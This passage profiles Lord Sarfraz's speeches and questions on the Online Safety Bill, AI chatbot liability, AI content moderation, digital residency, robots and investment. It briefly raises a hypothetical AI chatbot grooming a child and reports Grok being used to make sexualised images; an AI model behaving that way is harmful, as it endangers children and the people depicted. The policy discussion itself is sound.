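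He returned to defence in the chamber on 18 July 2025, with a speech on the Strategic Defence Review, the government's reassessment of what the armed forces need. Lord Sarfraz's *Strategic Defence Review* (2025), his office's page on the speech, gives the title and date but none of his argument, so it doesn't show whether he mentioned AI, drones or cyber defence, or whether he still wanted the limits he had discussed at AI UK. In November 2025 he asked about private capital, a subject much closer to his questions of 2023 than to his talks of 2024.

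## What has he said about regulating AI and attracting investment?

Lord Sarfraz made his fullest statement on regulating AI on 1 February 2023, in the Lords debate on the Online Safety Bill, which would make online platforms deal with illegal content and protect children. This was two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and eight weeks before he joined the weapons committee. He declared his interests in the technology industry and welcomed the Bill, but he found it "big, complicated and difficult to understand" and feared that it regulated the past.

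### Who answers for a chatbot

Parallel Parliament reproduces the speech, in which Lord Sarfraz made two points. The first was about metaverses, virtual worlds where people meet as avatars. The Bill dealt with photos, videos and text, but in a metaverse people also act, and an adult with a haptic glove, which transmits a sense of touch, could abuse a child there. He asked how closely an avatar could resemble a real child before the law applied. He said the companies wanted guidance, and he supported a colleague's amendment to make age verification mandatory.

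His other point was that the Bill was "completely silent on machine-generated content". He asked who would be responsible if an AI chatbot groomed a child, the owner of the dataset it had learned from or the server that carried the data. He had put this question to a chatbot, which replied that liability was "a complex issue", and he joked that AI bots were already trying to get out of it.

He left out the obvious candidate, the company that builds and runs the chatbot, which decides how to train the system and can switch it off. But he had found a real gap in the Bill. Lord Parkinson, the minister, replied in the same debate that the Bill covered metaverses and bots that interact with users' content, as on Twitter, but not bots controlled by the service itself, such as those handling customer service (Parallel Parliament, 2023). The Bill would therefore not cover a child talking alone to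 a company's own chatbot.

Sarfraz then put his name to Amendment 125, tabled by Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer. He was abroad on government business when the Lords debated it on 25 May 2023. Under the text in Parallel Parliament's *Committee (9th Day)* (2023), machine-generated content would count as user-generated if it met any one of four conditions:

- making or using it involved interacting with users' content;
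- it took the form or identity of a user;
- it was illegal, or of a kind the Bill listed as harmful;
- a user had helped to generate it with a prompt or other instruction, "however minimal".

Baroness Harding, who moved the amendment for Kidron, relied on evidence from a specialist police unit that offenders could already turn an ordinary photograph of a child they knew into realistic abuse images. They could also make thousands of images in minutes, and the police then had to work out which children were real.

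Baroness Fox objected that only large technology companies could afford the lawyers and engineers needed to avoid crippling liability. She pointed out that users in the European Union could not then use Google's Bard chatbot because of data protection rules. Sarfraz signed the amendment even though, as a venture capitalist, he might be expected to share her worry about start-ups. Her criticism applies best to the fourth condition, since nearly everything a chatbot writes is a response to a prompt.

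Lord Allan, a Liberal Democrat, extended Sarfraz's question about responsibility. Legal liability normally depends on identifying a "controlling mind", so he asked who would be liable if an AI system produced illegal material that neither its user nor its developer had intended or foreseen. He also asked how often a system used by millions could break the law before somebody had to turn it off.

Parkinson replied that the Bill already did what was needed. He mentioned ChatGPT only as a tool whose output people might share on social media, and he called bots run by the service provider "low risk". That description was reasonable for a customer service bot but poor for ChatGPT, which its provider also runs.

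The amendment might not have closed the gap either. The Bill's duties applied to search engines and to services where users can encounter each other's content. Even if a chatbot's replies counted as user content, no other user would encounter them, and Harding herself asked whether a service that doesn't let users encounter each other's content would escape the duties.

The Bill became law in October 2023, and *AI chatbots and online regulation*, by the regulator Ofcom, confirms the gap. The Act does not cover a chatbot if it talks only to its own user, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* reports that Ofcom admitted it lacked the power to deal with Elon Musk's chatbot Grok when people used it to make sexualised images of women and children.

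The Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April 2026 (MLex, *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties*, 2026), three years after Sarfraz's speech. It lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act to services that can produce AI-generated content, and companies that break the rules face penalties of up to 10% of global revenue, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*.

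In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), Kidron complains that the "very broad power is not matched by substance", because ministers can choose whether and when to use it. By November 2026 eight in ten British children were using AI chatbots, compared with two thirds of adults, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026).

### AI as a tool for policing the internet

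Sarfraz's other speech on AI rules treated the technology more as a remedy than a threat. He gave it on 17 July 2025, when the Lords debated arrests for online communication offences, which had roughly doubled in about seven years. Lord Frost, a fellow Conservative, wanted to abolish most of the laws behind the arrests. Sarfraz spoke about equipment instead. Parallel Parliament's *The UK's Demographic Future* (2025) prints his speech below a later one.

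He said officers could not be expected to do their offline jobs while watching more than 33 platforms, each with over 100 million monthly users. The police national database, which holds records of arrests that led to no conviction, had not been upgraded since 2019. He saw promise in predictive policing, including trials that try to tell where a group discussion is heading before it escalates, but warned that forces must use it ethically "to avoid overpolicing". He also suggested that platforms turn on filters for explicit images by default and let users opt out.

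He then turned to AI content moderation, in which software analyses text, images and video in real time. He said several platforms were testing it, but that nobody had yet set standards for its transparency and accuracy or for reducing its bias. He had raised a similar issue two years earlier, when he asked the weapons committee's witnesses about data audits. Again, he did not say what the standards should require or who should write them.

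Sarfraz's speech called for protecting free speech and privacy, but he also wanted software to find content that was "non-threatening but potentially very harmful". These aims are in tension, because the policing of that kind of speech had prompted the debate, and software has to read a private conversation to predict where it is going. Default filters are easier to defend, because a filter on the recipient's own phone can hide a picture without reporting it to anyone else.

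Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, answered only the part of Sarfraz's question about equipment, not the part about standards for AI. He said that the police had received an extra £1 billion that year and should look at modernising their equipment (Parallel Parliament, *Online Communication Offence Arrests*, 2025).

### A general AI law, and copyright

Sarfraz does not say in either speech whether Britain should have a general AI law. He did not speak in the Lords debate on advanced AI in July 2023, or in the March 2024 debate on a bill from Lord Holmes, a Conservative who wants such a law. Parallel Parliament's *1 Lord Sarfraz debates involving the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology* (2024) lists a single contribution, which was about the stock market.

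The pro-innovation approach of the 2023 white paper has outlasted the government that wrote it. In the July 2023 debate, the AI minister, Viscount Camrose, promised to protect the public "without holding businesses back", according to Akin Gump's *House of Lords Debates AI*. Labour planned to consult on an AI bill, but in 2025 the science minister, Lord Vallance, told peers only that the consultation would not come in September (Parallel Parliament, *Open Artificial Intelligence Service*, 2025). In June 2026 Holmes was still asking for a law and described the government's approach as "wait-and-see, voluntary and so-called domain-specific" (Westminster Brief, *AI Regulation Bill*).

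Sarfraz's requests would fit either policy, since an existing regulator or a new one could write guidance for metaverse companies or standards for AI moderation. His remarks on finance suggest he somewhat likes rules that help companies experiment. In 2021 he praised the City of London's digital sandbox, a scheme in which young firms test financial products, as "real-life better regulation in action", according to Parallel Parliament. But he said this in a friendly question about the City after Brexit, not about AI.

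In December 2024 he asked two written questions about copyright in the work that AI systems learn from and the art they produce. In answers published by UK Parliament, Vallance said the government's consultation would seek views on both.

### Digital residents and robots

He was much more forthcoming on 11 December 2025, when the Lords debated *Don't Stop Thinking About Tomorrow*, a report on Britain's changing population. More than half of his speech, titled *Preparing for the Age of Robots*, was about people (Lord Sarfraz, 2025). He argued that every country was competing for the same highly skilled workers and that many of these workers could contribute to the British economy without living in Britain.

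His main proposal was a British digital residency, set out in Parallel Parliament's *The UK's Demographic Future Debate* (2025). From abroad, a digital resident could start a British company, open a bank account, use the commercial courts, bid for British contracts and pay tax on income earned in the UK. The most successful might later earn a route to living in the country. He thought the scheme would place no strain "whatever on our public services".

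Estonia, his example, has run such a scheme since 2014. More than 100,000 foreigners have become e-residents and founded tens of thousands of companies, a large number for a country of about 1.4 million people. But an Estonian company gives a founder in India or Turkey a base inside the European Union, which Britain can no longer offer. The number of companies is also weak evidence of how many make money or pay much tax.

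Britain already lets foreigners do some of what he proposed. Someone living abroad can register a British company online and use the English courts. Opening a bank account is harder, because banks must check who their customers are and where their money comes from. A digital residency would be most useful if it gave banks an identity check they could trust. It would also need policing, since criminals have long used British shell companies to hide money. The scheme would add to public spending on courts, company registration and fraud investigation, but would cost far less than housing and health care for the same number of people.

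Sarfraz also wanted a one-year visa for digital nomads, people who work remotely while living abroad. He said that Portugal, Spain and Germany were attracting them while Britain had no such visa. Britain does let ordinary visitors do some remote work for an overseas employer, but for no more than six months and not as the main purpose of their trip.

He ended with robots, predicting that they would pick strawberries in Kent and build cars in the West Midlands. He said automated factories were drawing investment to high-wage countries, so robotics "does not kill manufacturing; it saves it". He told the House that robots were nice, saying they need no housing, GP appointments or visas for dependants and "so far, they have not willingly committed any crimes". He said they would "unquestionably" create local jobs maintaining, operating and renting out the machines.

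The claim about manufacturing is easier to defend than the one about jobs. In *Robots and Firms*, Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2021) found that Spanish manufacturers that adopted robots raised output by 20–25% within four years and took on more workers, while firms that did not adopt them lost jobs. This supports Sarfraz if the alternative to an automated British factory is a factory in another country.

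Results differ when economists count the workers in a whole area instead of a single firm. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) compared American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007 and estimated that one more robot per thousand workers cut the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.4%. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, Dauth and colleagues (2021) found that robots in Germany reduced manufacturing employment but that new service jobs offset the loss. So robots can save an industry while it employs fewer people, and whether displaced workers find other work has varied from country to country.

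All three studies cover older industrial robots, which mostly repeated fixed movements. A robot that can find a ripe strawberry under a leaf might replace many more kinds of worker. But many pickers in Kent are seasonal workers from abroad, which is why the example suited a debate on migration. If a farm cannot find enough pickers, buying a robot may not eliminate any local jobs and may create one for a technician.

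In a reply reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Baroness Anderson, answering for the government, said Sarfraz had raised "a series of interesting points about new technologies". She promised to reflect on them, "especially that robots are nice". She did not respond to his proposals for a digital residency or a nomad visa.

### Who should put up the money

Sarfraz has spoken about investment more often than any other subject. In March 2021 he welcomed a Budget with many schemes for start-ups but worried about what he called last-mile delivery. A fund that invests alongside private investors depends on one of them to lead, and he wanted those lead investors to seek out women, founders from ethnic minorities and businesses outside the usual places. A loan scheme run through banks depends on managers willing to lend to companies with no revenue and little collateral, and he thought most managers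 lacked the skills to do this. In a debate on space around the same time, he credited SpaceX's flights for NASA to close co-operation between government and a young company, according to Parallel Parliament.

By 13 November 2023 he was asking the state to do more. Parallel Parliament's *King's Speech* (2023) has his speech on critical minerals, the raw materials for products such as batteries, wind turbines and defence equipment. The subject was related to his earlier business interests in mineral exploration and battery recycling. He said China pays for exploration, mines, processing and transport, then signs a contract to buy the output for 30 years. He said Japan and South Korea had state bodies for this and Gulf states had sovereign wealth funds, but Britain had no equivalent and could not guarantee to buy what a mine produced.

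He wanted emergency stocks (possibly held overseas), joint buying with allies, and a state-owned "buyer of last resort". This buyer would make mines easier to finance, because lenders would know the output would sell even if prices fell, but taxpayers would bear the risk of falling prices instead. His precedent, the Low Carbon Contracts Company, is only a partial match because it tops up clean power generators' income when prices are low but does not buy or store their electricity. Under his proposal, the state would also have to manage stores of metal.

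In July 2024 he told the House of Lords that the Alternative Investment Market (AIM), the London Stock Exchange's market for smaller growing companies, had shrunk from 1,700 companies to just over 700 in 20 years. He said some of those left were "zombie companies" that raised just enough each year to stay in business. He urged the government to make the new national wealth fund and the British Business Bank invest in AIM companies, arguing that "If the wealth fund has confidence in AIM, others will too." But if the fund has to buy shares, its purchases no longer reflect its own judgement and give other investors little reason for confidence. Sarfraz seems to have known that money alone would not be enough, as he also called for a "total reset" of the market.

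At the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy on 17 November 2025, Lord Sarfraz asked Sir Anthony Finkelstein, a former chief scientific adviser for national security, whether he supported using private capital for national security priorities and whether there should be limits on it. Lord Sarfraz also asked if there were enough investors: "Has everyone left for Dubai or are there good groups left in this space?"

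Finkelstein did not mention Dubai, but he was delighted that the government planned more money for the National Security Strategic Investment Fund (NSSIF), which invests public money alongside private investors in national security technology, according to the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *Oral evidence* (2025). He thought it "shows the way", and said more private money would follow if the government set clear missions and gave companies certainty about what it would buy. He had earlier praised the fund for opening discussions with industry around "problem books". Investors can judge a start-up more easily when a customer has described the problem it needs solved.

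The remark about Dubai was partly a joke, and investment figures can't prove or disprove it. In January 2026 Lord Colgrain, a Conservative, told the Lords that only the United States and China were ahead of Britain in total investment in AI (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026). Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 gives the same order for private investment in 2024, though the United States was far ahead, with $109.1 billion against $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in Britain. These figures count money going into companies, not where investors live, and someone who has moved to Dubai can still back a company in Cambridge.

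Sarfraz might have had more support for a different worry, that British start-ups struggle to grow. A Lords committee warned of this in February 2025, in UK Parliament's *UK risks becoming an incubator economy*. Later in the November session, Sophia Gaston of King's College London told the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy that Britain had outstanding start-ups but did not let them become medium-sized companies, which left them open to foreign buyers.

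This is relevant to the part of Sarfraz's question that Finkelstein did not answer, about limits on private capital. Gaston's example was Newport Wafer Fab, the Welsh semiconductor plant that Sarfraz had asked about in the Lords. Ministers used the National Security and Investment Act to block its takeover by a Chinese-owned company, although the plant made older types of chip that the government had not thought to protect.
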